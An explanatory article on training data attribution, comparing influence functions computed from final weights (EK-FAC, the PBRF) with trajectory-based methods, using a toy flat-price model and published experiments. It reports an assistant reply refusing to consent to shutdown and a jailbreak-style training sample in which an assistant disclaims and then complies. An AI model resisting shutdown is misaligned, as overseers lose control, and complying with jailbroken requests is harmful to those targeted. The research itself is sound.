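# Can influence functions computed on final weights replace attribution that uses the training run?

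## What are the two ways of tracing behaviour to training data, and what access does each need?

Training data attribution scores training examples by how much they affect a chosen behaviour of the trained model, which can be anything from a small regression to a large language model. The behaviour is usually the model's output on one input, and the input and output together are called the query. Researchers mostly measure a query by its loss, which is higher when the prediction is worse. For a language model, the loss is high when the model gives the text a low probability. Developers use the scores to debug models and to look for mislabelled or poisoned data.

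Attribution differs from searching the training set for text that resembles the query. Li, Le and colleagues (2026), in *LoRIF*, scored the 2.2 million fine-tuning examples of OLMo-3-7B, an openly released language model, and looked for examples that ranked at the top for many queries. One was a jailbreak-style sample in which the user presents a request for a discriminatory monologue as fiction, and the assistant adds a disclaimer and then complies. It ranked first for queries about verbal abuse, consumer negligence law and family dynamics, which look nothing like it. A search by similarity of the model's internal representations had missed it. Li and colleagues suggest, only as a plausible reading, that the model may have picked up a habit of disclaiming and then complying. They did not test this by retraining the model without the sample.

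### A model with one weight

A toy example shows what the scores are meant to estimate. A model predicts the price of a flat by multiplying its size by the model's only weight, *w*. The training set has three flats. A has size 1 and sold for 2, B has size 1 and sold for 4, and C has size 2 and sold for 6. Training minimises the average squared error, which gives *w* = 3. The query is a fourth flat, of size 2, that sold for 5. The model predicts 6, so the query loss is (6 − 5)² = 1.

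If we delete A and retrain, the weight settles at 3.2 and the query loss rises to 1.96. This increase of 0.96 is A's leave-one-out effect, the change in query loss when the model is retrained without one example. B's effect is −0.64, so B was making this prediction worse. C is the same size as the query flat and looks like the most relevant of the three, but its effect is exactly zero because A and B alone already give *w* = 3.

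Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, write the general version as

$$\tau_{\mathrm{LOO}}(z_q, z_m) = f(z_q;\, \theta(D \setminus \{z_m\})) - f(z_q;\, \theta(D))$$

Here *z_q* is the query, *z_m* is the deleted example, and *D* is the training set. The function θ(·) gives the weights that result from training on a given set, and *f* is the quantity measured on the query, such as its loss.

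The formula requires one retraining for every example, so nobody computes it across a large corpus. Li and colleagues did it for 50 sequences out of a set of 1,024, using GPT2-small, a language model with 124 million weights. They had to repeat each deletion under 50 random seeds, which brought the total to 2,550 training runs. Applying the same protocol to every sequence in WikiText-103, a modest corpus they used elsewhere in the paper, would take about 11.6 million runs.

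So practical methods use calculus instead of retraining. They start with the gradient, the slope of an example's loss with respect to the weights, which gives the direction and strength of that example's pull on them. At *w* = 3 the gradients of A, B and C are 2, −2 and 0. One family of methods combines these with the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which measures the loss's curvature in each direction of weight space. With a single weight the Hessian is a single number, 12 for the three flats together. Dividing A's gradient by 12 predicts that *w* will shift by 0.17 if A is removed; the true shift is 0.2. Multiplying the predicted shift by the slope of the query loss, 4, predicts that the query loss will rise by 0.67; the true rise is 0.96.

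That calculation is a final-weights influence function. It uses the final weight and the three flats, but no record of how *w* reached 3. In a large model the Hessian is far too big to store, so researchers use compact approximations such as EK-FAC.

The other family, trajectory-based attribution, follows how the weights change during training. Suppose training starts at *w* = 0 and each update moves *w* against the average gradient, scaled by one eighth. The weight then goes 0, 1.5, 2.25, 2.63 and on towards 3. This sequence is the training trajectory, and a copy of the weights saved at any point along it is a checkpoint. C accounts for two thirds of the first update, even though its gradient is zero at the end of training, and trajectory-based methods can take that contribution into account. The simplest methods add up gradient products at a few checkpoints. The most thorough, unrolled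 differentiation, differentiates the final weights through every update.

The toy case also shows how much the training path can matter. If training stops after three updates, with or without C, deleting C lowers the weight from 2.63 to 1.73 and raises the query loss from 0.06 to 2.34. This is the largest effect of deleting any of the three flats, even though deleting C has no effect once training has converged. Training of real neural networks also often stops short of the exact minimum.

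### Who holds what

*Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (Wei, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) sorts attribution problems by what the person doing the attribution can access.

| Access setting | What the attributor has besides the corpus | What the scores describe |
|---|---|---|
| Training algorithm available | The training procedure, and the means to run it again on altered data | The training algorithm |
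| Checkpoints available | Weights or gradients saved during the run, and details such as learning rates | The training trajectory |
| Final model only | The finished weights | The final model |

The top two rows usually apply when the developer does its own attribution. The bottom row applies to anyone who downloads a model from a platform such as Hugging Face. It also applies to a developer that kept no record during training, if the run was too expensive to repeat.

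The name "final model only" is a little misleading, because all three settings assume access to the training corpus. An influence function needs the gradient of every example it scores, and estimating the curvature also requires training examples, so the weights alone are not enough. Li and colleagues used the published weights of Apertus-70B, another open model, and its 3.8 million published fine-tuning examples. They spent about 180 hours on two H200 processors computing and storing compressed gradients before they could score anything. Someone with only part of a corpus can score that part, but can't tell whether the rest contains a more influential example.

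Trajectory-based methods need more access than this, and how much more varies a good deal. In the comparison by Bae and colleagues, influence functions use one set of weights, and full unrolling uses the weights from every update. SOURCE, their approximation to unrolling, used six checkpoints in most of their experiments. "Access to the training run" can therefore mean a few extra checkpoint files or a complete log, which takes far more storage for a model with billions of weights.

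Access also determines which question can be answered. Someone who can rerun training can measure an example's contribution, which is its effect on the model during training. Wei and colleagues argue that with only the final model there is no way to "go back in time" and recover contributions. They propose measuring sensitivity instead, which is how the finished model would respond to the example now, and they use further training as the standard for judging it. An auditor who wants to know where a behaviour came from is asking about contribution. Sensitivity may well match contribution for a given model, but that needs evidence.

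### Checking the scores

The obvious way to test an attribution method is to delete single examples, retrain, and compare the results. Besides taking a lot of compute, this is complicated by randomness. A network usually starts from random weights and sees its data in random order, so two runs on identical data produce different models. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, therefore treat training as drawing a model from a distribution, and deleting an example as changing that distribution. The change need not affect the average. In a small regression problem, they found that removing one example moved the mean prediction most, while removing another moved it only modestly but made the predictions vary much more from run to run.

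For single examples, the scatter between training runs tends to be larger than the effect. In *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023) repeatedly trained small image classifiers on 150 handwritten digits and on 500 photographs, with and without each training image. For each pair of training and test images, they computed a p-value, roughly the chance of seeing an effect that large if the true effect were zero. By convention, a value under 0.05 counts as a real effect. When the starting weights varied, the average p-value was 0.33 for the digits and 0.69 for the photographs. When only the order of the data varied, it was 0.03 for the digits and 0.49 for the photographs. Pairs with a clear effect were rare. One image out of 150 is a far bigger share of the data than one document in a pretraining corpus, so the problem is unlikely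 to be milder there.

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, put the difficulty into a formula. If *f* is the outcome of a random retraining and *f̂* the prediction of an attribution method, the expected squared error splits in two:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f - f)^2\big] = \big(\hat f - \mathbb{E}[f]\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(f)$$

A better method can shrink the squared gap between the prediction and the average outcome. The variance in outcomes comes from training randomness, and no method can reduce it. One remedy is to average over many retrainings, which gives an answer about the training algorithm, namely what a new model would typically do without this example. Another is to fix the starting weights and the data order, which removes the variance and gives an answer about one specific model. The second answer is closer to what people mean when they ask why a particular model did something,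 but only someone who can reproduce the run exactly can check it by retraining.

In their test on GPT2-small, Li and colleagues paired each run that left out an example with a run on the full set that shared its starting weights and batches, then averaged over 50 seeds. Two influence-function methods that use compressed gradients, LoGRA and LoRIF, agreed moderately with the measured effects, with average rank correlations of 0.36 and 0.40. Enough runs do therefore average out the noise, at least on a set of 1,024 sequences.

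Most researchers delete many examples at once instead, since a larger change to the data stands out better from the noise. The standard measure is the linear datamodeling score, or LDS, which Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, introduced. One draws *M* random subsets of the training set, often half of it each time, and retrains on every subset *S_j*. The attribution method's prediction for a subset is the sum of its scores τ_i over the examples in that subset. The LDS is the rank correlation ρ between actual and predicted outcomes:

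$$\mathrm{LDS}(\tau, z_q) = \rho\Big(\big\{f(z_q;\theta(S_j))\big\}_{j=1}^{M},\ \Big\{\textstyle\sum_{i \in S_j} \tau_i\Big\}_{j=1}^{M}\Big)$$

A value of 1 means the method put all the retrained models in the right order, and 0 means it did no better than chance. Researchers average the result over many queries. With the three flats there are three subsets of two. Take the influence scores from above, so that A gets +0.67 for lowering the query loss, B gets −0.67 and C gets 0:

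| Flats kept | Query loss after retraining | Sum of scores |
|---|---|---|
| A and C | 0.36 | +0.67 |
| A and B | 1.00 | 0 |
| B and C | 1.96 | −0.67 |

Rows with higher sums always have lower losses, so the LDS is 1 when *f* is minus the loss. If the method had put two neighbouring rows in the wrong order, the LDS would be 0.5. The score for A was well off in size (0.67 against 0.96), but this did not lower the LDS, because a rank correlation depends only on order. Values near 1 are unusual for neural networks. On GPT2-small, LoRIF scored 0.14 with 4 gigabytes of stored gradients and 0.21 with 17 gigabytes.

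Computing the LDS takes less computation than deleting examples one by one, but it still requires training many models. Park and colleagues think 100 to 500 are enough for an estimate. Li and colleagues used 500, five for each of 100 subsets. Bae and colleagues trained up to 100 models per subset on their smallest tasks, and found that the LDS of several methods rose as they averaged over more runs. A low LDS can therefore reflect noisy retraining as much as a poor method, and scores from papers with different protocols aren't directly comparable. When Bae and colleagues tried subsets that leave out just one example, the LDS of every method they tested dropped sharply, as one would expect from the results of Nguyen and colleagues.

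The LDS treats a group's effect as the sum of its members' effects, which is not always accurate. If a corpus contains the same fact twice, removing either copy alone may change nothing while removing both erases the fact, and no pair of additive scores can represent that.

Subset-removal tests evaluate the top of the ranking, which is the part an auditor would read. The experimenter deletes the examples that a method ranks as most helpful to a query, retrains, and measures how much worse the model does on that query. Bae and colleagues did this for 100 correctly classified test examples per task, counting how many the retrained models got wrong. The full procedure requires up to 1,800 retrainings per method. Li and colleagues ran a similar test on WikiText-103 with ten queries, measuring perplexity, a transform of the loss that is higher when the model assigns the text lower probability.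 Removing the 128 sequences that LoRIF ranked highest, about 0.06% of the corpus, raised perplexity by 0.87 on average, and removing the top quarter raised it by 13.1. Removing the bottom quarter lowered it by 4.2. Deleting data also shortened training, so part of the damage from the larger deletions may have come from fewer updates. Comparing methods at equal deletion size is fairer, and LoRIF and LoGRA had similar results on that comparison.

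For models too large to retrain, Li and colleagues use the tail-patch score. They take one more training step on the top-ranked examples, starting from the finished weights, and record how much the probability of the query's output rises. On GPT2-small, this score closely tracked the LDS across gradient-based methods. But it measures the model's sensitivity at the finished weights, so it is a poor way to compare methods that use only those weights with methods that use the training run.

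The comparison matters to a developer deciding what to publish or hand to an auditor. If scores from the final weights and the corpus predict the results of retraining about as well as scores from the training run, outsiders need only the weights and the corpus to trace behaviour to data. If they predict much less well, the developer would also have to release at least some checkpoints, and perhaps the optimizer's state and the order in which the model saw its data.

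## How are influence scores computed from final weights, and what do they measure?

Influence functions come from robust statistics, where researchers have used them since the 1970s to estimate how one data point affects a fitted model. Koh and Liang brought them to deep learning in 2017. The method calculates how the model's weights would change if an example counted slightly more or less in the training loss. It uses a small change because calculus handles those better than all-or-nothing changes such as deleting the example.

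### The derivation

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, write the training objective with an extra term for the example *z_m*:

$$\theta^\star(\epsilon) = \arg\min_\theta\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathcal{L}(z_i,\theta) + \epsilon\,\mathcal{L}(z_m,\theta)$$

Here *N* is the number of training examples and 𝓛 is the loss on one of them. Setting ε to zero gives the model as trained, −1/*N* deletes the example, and 1/*N* adds a second copy of it. At a minimum the gradient of the objective is zero. If 𝒥 stands for the average training loss, then

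$$\nabla \mathcal{J}(\theta^\star(\epsilon)) + \epsilon\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(z_m,\theta^\star(\epsilon)) = 0$$

This must stay true as ε changes, so the derivative of the left side with respect to ε is also zero. At ε = 0 that gives

$$H\,\frac{d\theta^\star}{d\epsilon} + \nabla\mathcal{L}(z_m,\theta^\star) = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{d\theta^\star}{d\epsilon} = -H^{-1}\nabla\mathcal{L}(z_m,\theta^\star)$$

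*H* is the Hessian of the average loss. A result called the implicit function theorem guarantees that the minimum moves smoothly with ε, provided *H* has an inverse. The chain rule then turns the change in the weights into a change in the query measurement *f*:

$$\mathcal{I}_f(z_m) = -\nabla f(\theta^\star)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(z_m,\theta^\star)$$

The score is minus the product of the query gradient, the inverse Hessian and the example gradient. Multiplying it by −1/*N* gives the predicted effect of deleting the example. The inverse Hessian increases the contribution of flat directions, where the loss on the other examples curves so little that slightly upweighting one example moves the weights a long way.

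For flat A in the toy model, the predicted effect was 0.67, while the true effect was 0.96. The prediction ignores that deleting A also removes A's share of the curvature, and accounting for this would raise it to 0.80. The remaining error of 0.16 arises because the prediction uses a single slope to approximate the query loss, which is curved. Both errors shrink when the deleted example is a small part of a large dataset.

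The derivation assumes that the loss has a single minimum and that training reached it. Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights meets these conditions, but neural networks usually don't. A network with more weights than its data can determine has many equally good minima, so the loss is flat in some directions and the Hessian has no inverse. Developers also stop training early to save money or avoid overfitting. The gradient is then nonzero, and the loss may curve downwards in some directions. *Steering by Influence* (2026), which uses influence scores to weight the data for steering a model's internal activations, treats the classical formula as undefined in this situation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, reports that the original formula performs poorly in practice.

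### EK-FAC step by step

The usual fix is to replace the Hessian with a better-behaved matrix and add a constant to its diagonal. EK-FAC reduces the computation enough to make this practical for language models. Grosse and colleagues' version has the following steps.

Gauss-Newton curvature takes the place of the Hessian:

$$G = \mathbb{E}\big[J^\top H_{\hat y}\,J\big]$$

*J* holds the derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its weights, and *H_ŷ* is the curvature of the loss as a function of those outputs. *G* keeps the curvature that comes from the loss but drops the part that comes from the network's own nonlinearity, treating the outputs as linear in the weights near their current values. For the usual losses, *G* has no negative curvature. For a language model, it equals an average over products of gradients. Anyone with the weights can estimate this average by running training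 text through the model, sampling each next token from the model's own predictions, and backpropagating. Using the true next tokens instead would give a different matrix with worse properties.

For a model with 52 billion weights, *G* would have about 52 billion rows. EK-FAC therefore keeps one block per layer and ignores interactions between layers. Grosse and colleagues also considered only the multilayer perceptrons, which process each token separately and hold most of a transformer's weights. They treated the attention and embedding weights as fixed, which probably hides some influence.

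Even one block is too big to store. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 16,384 outputs has 67 million weights, and its block would have about 4.5 quadrillion entries. But each token's gradient for such a layer has a simple form, since it is the product of the layer's input activations *a* and the gradient *g* at the layer's outputs. If activations and output gradients vary independently, the block splits into two factors:

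$$G_\ell \approx A \otimes S,\qquad A=\mathbb{E}[a a^\top],\quad S=\mathbb{E}[g g^\top]$$

The symbol ⊗ is the Kronecker product, which multiplies every entry of one matrix by the whole of the other. In the example, the two factors have about 17 million and 268 million entries. Inverting the product only requires inverting each factor.

EK-FAC corrects for the crude independence assumption. It keeps the directions in weight space that the eigenvectors of *A* and *S* together define, but remeasures the curvature along each one by projecting sampled gradients onto it and averaging the squares. In a transformer, this also corrects for a second simplification. The gradient for a text sequence is a sum over its tokens, and Grosse and colleagues fitted *A* and *S* as though the tokens were independent, whereas the new measurements use the full sum. Errors remain wherever the eigenvectors of the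 true curvature matrix differ from these directions.

Damping adds a positive constant λ to the curvature in every direction. This barely affects a direction whose curvature is a hundred times λ, but one whose curvature is a hundredth of λ is treated as if its curvature were roughly λ, which keeps nearly flat directions from dominating the score. According to Wei and colleagues, damping also keeps the predicted change in the weights small enough for the approximation to hold, and prevents the calculation from diverging where the true Hessian has negative curvature. Grosse and colleagues set λ in each layer to a tenth of the layer's average curvature. The choice of λ matters because a very large value removes the effect of curvature, leaving a plain dot product of two gradients. Some theory ties the right value to how long the model trained.

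Inversion now only requires rotating the query gradient into the chosen directions, dividing each component by its curvature plus λ, and rotating back. A training example's score is, up to sign, the dot product of its gradient with the resulting vector.

For a layer with *M* inputs and *P* outputs, the requirements are as follows.

| Step | Data needed | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate *A* and *S* | A sample of training text, with next tokens drawn from the model | Forward and backward passes over the sample |
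| Find their eigenvectors | None | About *M*³ + *P*³ operations, once per model |
| Measure the corrected curvatures | A sample of training text again | More passes, and storage for *M*² + *P*² + *MP* numbers |
| Damp, invert and apply to a query | The query | About *M*²*P* + *MP*² operations per query |
| Score the training examples | Every candidate example, with its true text | One gradient per example |

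The layer with 4,096 inputs has 5.25 times as many stored numbers as weights. Grosse and colleagues split the blocks further in their largest models to save memory. None of these steps uses a checkpoint, an optimizer state or the order of the data.

The last row takes the most compute. Computing a gradient for every sequence in a pretraining corpus takes as much compute as pretraining, and a naive search would repeat that for every query. Grosse and colleagues tried two shortcuts. They first used a keyword filter to pick 10,000 candidate sequences per query, but this tends to miss sequences related to the query only in meaning. They also compressed the query vectors so that hundreds fit in memory, then scored all of them against each training gradient as it was computed. With the second method they scanned at least 10 million sequences, which is still a fraction of the corpus.

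Before EK-FAC, researchers mostly used LiSSA, an algorithm that approximates the inverse by repeated small corrections. It can take thousands of steps, each requiring at least as much compute as a gradient, and it must be rerun for every query.

### The proximal Bregman response function

With damping and Gauss-Newton curvature, the score no longer approximates retraining, even on paper. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, worked out what it approximates instead. They called it the proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF:

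$$\theta^s(\epsilon) = \arg\min_\theta\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D_{\mathcal{L}_i}\big(h(\theta,x_i),\,h(\theta^s,x_i)\big) + \epsilon\,\mathcal{L}(z_m,\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^s\rVert^2$$

Here θ^s stands for the finished weights, converged or not, and *h* gives the network's output on an input *x_i*. The first term penalises any change in the outputs on the training data. The second raises or lowers the weight of the chosen example, and the third penalises movement of the weights, with the damping constant as its strength. *D* is a Bregman divergence, which measures how far a new output *y* has moved from the old output *y^s*:

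$$D_{\mathcal{L}_i}(y,y^s) = \mathcal{L}_i(y) - \mathcal{L}_i(y^s) - \nabla\mathcal{L}_i(y^s)^\top (y-y^s)$$

For squared error it is just the squared difference between the two outputs.

At ε = 0 the finished weights minimise this objective because every penalty is zero. So the earlier derivation applies without assuming that training converged, and the weights' response is −(*G* + λ*I*)⁻¹∇𝓛(*z_m*, θ^s), where *I* is the identity matrix. As *Steering by Influence* stresses, this expression is the exact influence on the PBRF. It is no longer exact when someone approximates *G* with EK-FAC or uses the slope to predict the effect of a full deletion.

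The PBRF differs from retraining in the toy model if training stops after three updates, at *w* = 2.63. Continuing to train without A would move the weight to 3.2, but most of that movement is unrelated to A, because the weight would have risen to 3 even with A included. The PBRF for deleting A, without damping, moves the weight only to 2.75, because it keeps the other predictions near their current values rather than letting them improve.

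### How far the PBRF lies from retraining

To measure the gap, Bae and colleagues (2022) trained networks on several tasks and deleted 20 random training examples, one at a time. For each deletion they built a chain of models that ran from full retraining to the influence estimate, changing one thing at each link. The distance between neighbouring models' outputs on the training data gave the size of the link. There are five:

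- The warm-start gap separates retraining from the original starting weights and continuing from the finished ones.
- The proximity gap comes from the penalty on moving the weights.
- The non-convergence gap comes from replacing the training loss with the penalty on changed outputs.
- The linearization error comes from treating the response to deletion as a straight line.
- The solver error comes from computing the inverse only approximately.

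| Model and data | Warm start | Proximity | Non-convergence | Linearization | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, cancer data | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Small network, clothing images | 2.97 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| ResNet-20, handwritten digits | 4.43 | 4.06 | 4.94 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Two-layer transformer, news text | 57.9 | 30.8 | 61.7 | 5.0 | 3.3 |

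The rows have different output scales, so values can only be compared within a row. Logistic regression meets the assumptions of the derivation, and its gap is zero. In the neural networks, the first three columns account for almost all of the gap. Linearization and solver errors are largest in the language model, at about 5% of the total.

The correlations show the same pattern. For five networks trained on a tenth of the MNIST digits, influence estimates of the change in test loss had correlations of 0.81 to 0.99 with the PBRF, but −0.55 to 0.45 with retraining from scratch. Rank correlations with the PBRF were lower in some cases, such as 0.52 for one small convolutional network. Twenty deletions is a small sample, and some of the mismatch with retraining may be the kind of noise that Nguyen and colleagues measured. But Bae and colleagues reused the starting weights and the original run's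 batch order, which should have reduced the noise.

They conclude that influence functions accurately estimate something other than the effect of retraining, and so aren't "fragile" as earlier work had claimed. This is persuasive for the non-convergence gap, since people who ask about an example's influence don't want to measure the effect of training for longer, but the warm-start gap is harder to dismiss.

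Suppose the toy model gets a second weight, *v*, which it adds to the price of any flat with a garden. We also add flat D to the training set. It has size 1, sold for 10, and is the only flat with a garden. Training gives *w* = 3 and *v* = 7, which fits D exactly. No other flat affects *v*, so if we delete D, *v* stays at zero when we retrain from zero and at 7 when we continue from the finished weights. The influence function gives D a score of zero because D's gradient is zero at the final weights. This matches the result of continuing from the finished weights, even though only D's gradients moved *v* from zero to 7 during training.

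Some of the warm-start gap in real networks has a different cause. A small change early in training can send the network to a different minimum for reasons that have little to do with the deleted example's content.

Bae and colleagues also tested how these gaps and errors change under different conditions, using a small network trained on the digits. Longer training shrank the non-convergence gap, and a stronger penalty on large weights shrank the overall discrepancy. More damping reduced the linearization and solver errors but widened the proximity gap. Deleting more examples at once sharply increased the linearization error and also widened the warm-start gap, so both may be large in tests such as the LDS, which often leave out half the data.

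The PBRF can still be useful when it doesn't match retraining. Bae and colleagues gave random labels to a tenth of the training digits and ranked examples by how strongly each affected its own loss. Inspecting the top 20% of the PBRF ranking found more than 80% of the mislabelled digits. Influence functions also did clearly better than inspecting digits at random.

### Checking EK-FAC on language models

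The 2022 experiments used LiSSA, so they did not test the extra approximations in EK-FAC. Grosse and colleagues tested those against the PBRF. On small regression and image tasks, where they could solve the PBRF objective accurately, they scored 500 random training examples for each query and averaged the correlations over ten queries. They repeated the test with five queries on a language model with 810 million weights, where they could only approximate the PBRF by running many optimizer steps. In every case EK-FAC did about as well as LiSSA, and when there were several queries it took a small fraction of the computing time. Both beat a plain dot product of gradients.

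They then applied EK-FAC to models with 6.4, 22 and 52 billion weights, but did not run the PBRF test at those sizes. Any estimate of the scores' accuracy for these models is therefore extrapolated from the smaller model.

One query was an AI assistant's reply refusing to consent to being shut down. For the 810-million-weight model, the top sequences shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the reply but were otherwise mostly unrelated to it. For the 52-billion-weight model, the top sequence was a scene from a novel in which a spaceship's crew prepare to leave behind its lonely computer, Hal. Larger models showed this shift from shared words to shared themes across many kinds of query, including mathematics, programming and text in other languages.

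A score of 1 means that adding one copy of a sequence would raise the log-probability of the whole reply by 1, making the reply about 2.7 times as likely. Across eight queries to the largest model, no sequence reached 1, and few exceeded 0.1. In the 22-billion-weight model, the top 1% of sequences accounted for 12% to 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. Grosse and colleagues infer that these replies drew on many sequences rather than on a few memorised ones. They also found that a sequence had almost no influence if the phrase matching the reply came before the phrase matching the prompt.

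All of these findings describe the PBRF at best. Grosse and colleagues expect their scores to miss changes that reorganise a model during training, such as the formation of complex internal circuits or a global rearrangement of its representations. The PBRF keeps the model close to its finished state, so it can't show what would have happened if such a change had come later or not at all. They leave open how well the PBRF captures the aspects of training they want to understand. They studied only pretrained models, although many of the queries came from a fine-tuned assistant. Their scores therefore concern how the model became able to produce a reply, not why the assistant chose it.

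### Further training as the standard

Agreement with the PBRF is a weak test in one respect, because Bae and colleagues designed the PBRF to match influence functions. Wei and colleagues object to this and propose a standard that uses the ordinary training loss. One takes the finished model and trains it further, once on the full data and once without the example:

$$a_m = \mathbb{E}_\xi\Big[f\big(z_q;\,\theta^s_\xi(D\setminus\{z_m\})\big) - f\big(z_q;\,\theta^s_\xi(D)\big)\Big]$$

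Here θ^s_ξ(·) is the finished model's weights after further training on the given set in a random order ξ. Subtracting the full-data run removes the effect of training for longer, and averaging over orders removes the effect of the random order. In the toy model stopped at 2.63, further training ends at 3 with A and at 3.2 without it, so the comparison isolates the 0.2 shift from removing A.

Bae and colleagues had tried a version of this without the averaging. On four small datasets, its correlation with influence estimates ranged from 0.52 to 0.92. When they continued training without the example and didn't correct for the extra training, the correlation was only 0.05 to 0.44.

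Wei and colleagues ran the averaged version on six datasets. They trained small networks on four tabular datasets, which covered concrete strength, building energy efficiency, credit and personal income. They also trained a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and fine-tuned BERT, an older language model, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They left out 100 examples one at a time on the tabular data and 50 on the others, and repeated the further training for each example with 100 random orders of the data. The further training took about 1,000 hours of processor time for BERT alone. They then used cosine similarity to compare the results with the scores from eight attribution methods. Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of scores are proportional and 0 when they are unrelated.

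First-order methods, which use gradients but no curvature, scored high at first but declined as further training continued. The plain dot product was among the best at the start. Influence functions with LiSSA or a similar solver were steadier and sometimes improved with further training, but they never matched the first-order methods' best scores. EK-FAC did worse than LiSSA on three of the tabular datasets and as well or better on the other three datasets. Using the true Hessian instead of the Gauss-Newton matrix made LiSSA consistently worse.

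Dot products work well early on because, after one ordinary gradient update, the weights of the two runs differ by a multiple of the example's gradient, which makes a dot product nearly exact. As the runs continue, the other examples pull the weights back, harder in steep directions than in flat ones, so curvature starts to matter. An influence function estimates where this process would settle. Wei and colleagues suggest that influence functions may be a better long-range approximation than dot products without being especially good at any point.

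Some of the shortfall may come from the damping constant, because similarity rose with it and Wei and colleagues did not tune it fully. More damping also brings an influence function closer to a dot product, so the two families differ partly in degree. Wei and colleagues also derived a correction to the example's gradient for when the final weights haven't converged, which accounts for where further training would take them. Existing methods omit this term, and the experiments did too.

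On the image and text data, every method had much lower similarity. For the film reviews, almost all of the further-training scores were close to zero, and the same two training sentences were the most influential for nearly every test sentence, so these scores give little to compare the methods with. Averaging over more random orders raised the similarity everywhere, though most of the gain came within the first 10 or 20 orders.

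### Present sensitivity and past contribution

Wei and colleagues argue that gradient-based scores are better suited to measuring sensitivity than contribution. They also found almost no relation between the scores and the results of retraining from scratch on the concrete and energy datasets. That is strong evidence against reading the scores as contributions in those two models, but it may not hold for others. Li and colleagues found moderate agreement on GPT2-small, which suggests that a model's present sensitivity can carry some information about how the model was formed. These results don't show whether better curvature solvers would recover more of that information.

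Sensitivity is the right quantity for some purposes, such as predicting which examples would change the current model in another round of training. It can also help find mislabeled examples. Wei and colleagues flipped the labels of a fifth of the examples they tested. Further-training scores separated flipped from unflipped film reviews almost perfectly, at 0.995 on a scale where 0.5 is chance, but reached only 0.76 on the credit data and 0.63 on the income data.

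An auditor tracing where a behaviour came from, though, needs to know how much each example contributed, whereas scores from final weights measure sensitivity. The flat with the garden, for example, has a sensitivity of zero but a large contribution. A reviewer of the paper by Wei and colleagues raised a similar worry, that sensitivity may be hard to measure once a model has saturated on an example. A language model that predicts a document almost perfectly has only a small gradient on it, so a damped score can be small even if the model learned the passage from that document. A low score from final weights therefore doesn't show that an example had no part in shaping the model.

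## How do trajectory-based methods use the training run, and how accurate are they?

Trajectory-based methods use an example's gradient at the updates that included it, when the model had not yet learned the example and the gradient was still large. It is hard to work out how much of the effect of those updates remained at the end of training. Unrolled differentiation calculates this update by update, while methods that need less compute mostly leave it out.

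### Unrolled differentiation

Hara, Nitanda and Maehara (2019), in *Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD*, derived the calculation for stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the weights using one small batch of examples at a time:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \frac{\eta_t}{b}\sum_{z_i \in \mathcal{B}_t} \nabla\mathcal{L}(z_i,\theta_t)$$

Here 𝓑_t is the batch at update *t*, *b* is the number of examples in it, and η_t is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step.

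Now imagine a second run with the same starting weights and the same batches, except that it skips the example *z_m* at update *k*. Let Δ_t be the second run's weights minus the first run's. Just after the skipped update, the two runs differ by the push that *z_m* would have given:

$$\Delta_{k+1} = \frac{\eta_k}{b}\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(z_m,\theta_k)$$

From then on both runs process identical batches, but from slightly different weights, so their gradients differ too. If Δ_t is small, the gradients differ by about *H_t*Δ_t, where *H_t* is the Hessian of the loss on batch *t*. Each later update therefore changes the difference between the runs as follows:

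$$\Delta_{t+1} \approx (I-\eta_t H_t)\,\Delta_t$$

Applying this repeatedly until the last update gives

$$\Delta_T \approx \frac{\eta_k}{b}\,(I-\eta_{T-1}H_{T-1})\cdots(I-\eta_{k+1}H_{k+1})\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(z_m,\theta_k)$$

The dot product of Δ_T with the query gradient at the final weights estimates how much the query would change. Hara and colleagues call the method SGD-influence. If training used the example several times, they compute one term for each use and add the terms.

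The gradient on the right is the example's gradient at the step when the model saw it, and η_k/*b* scales it to the size of the example's contribution to that update. Each bracket gives the effect of one later update on the resulting shift in the weights. In a direction with curvature *h*, the update multiplies the shift by 1 − η*h*. The shift therefore shrinks quickly in directions of high curvature and persists in flat ones. If the curvature is negative, the multiplier is above 1 and the shift grows.

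In the toy model with three flats, every update uses all three, the learning rate is one eighth and the average curvature is 4, so each bracket equals one half. Flat C's gradients at the three updates are −24, −12 and −6. Leaving C out of the first update would lower the weight by 1, but the next two updates would each halve this difference, reducing it to 0.25. Leaving it out of the second would lower the weight by 0.5, which the third update would halve to 0.25. Leaving it out of the third would lower the final weight by 0.25. C's three appearances therefore affect the final weight equally, although its first gradient was four times its last.

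The formula also shows why exact unrolling needs so much of the training record. The gradient requires the weights at update *k*, and each bracket requires the weights, the batch and the learning rate at a later update. The order of the data determines both when the model trained on *z_m* and which batches came afterwards. Hara and colleagues' algorithm saves all of this at every update. It then works backwards from the query gradient, multiplying by one bracket at a time, so a single backward pass scores every training example for that query. The pass doesn't build a Hessian, because software can compute a Hessian's product with a vector directly.

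Storage is the main obstacle to unrolling a training run exactly. One copy of a model with a billion weights takes 2 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so saving a copy after each of 100,000 updates would take 200 terabytes. In 2024, Bae and colleagues knew of no exact unrolling of a model with more than about 300,000 weights. They designed SOURCE to avoid the storage problem. Ilyas and Engstrom's MAGIC has since differentiated exactly through the training of larger models.

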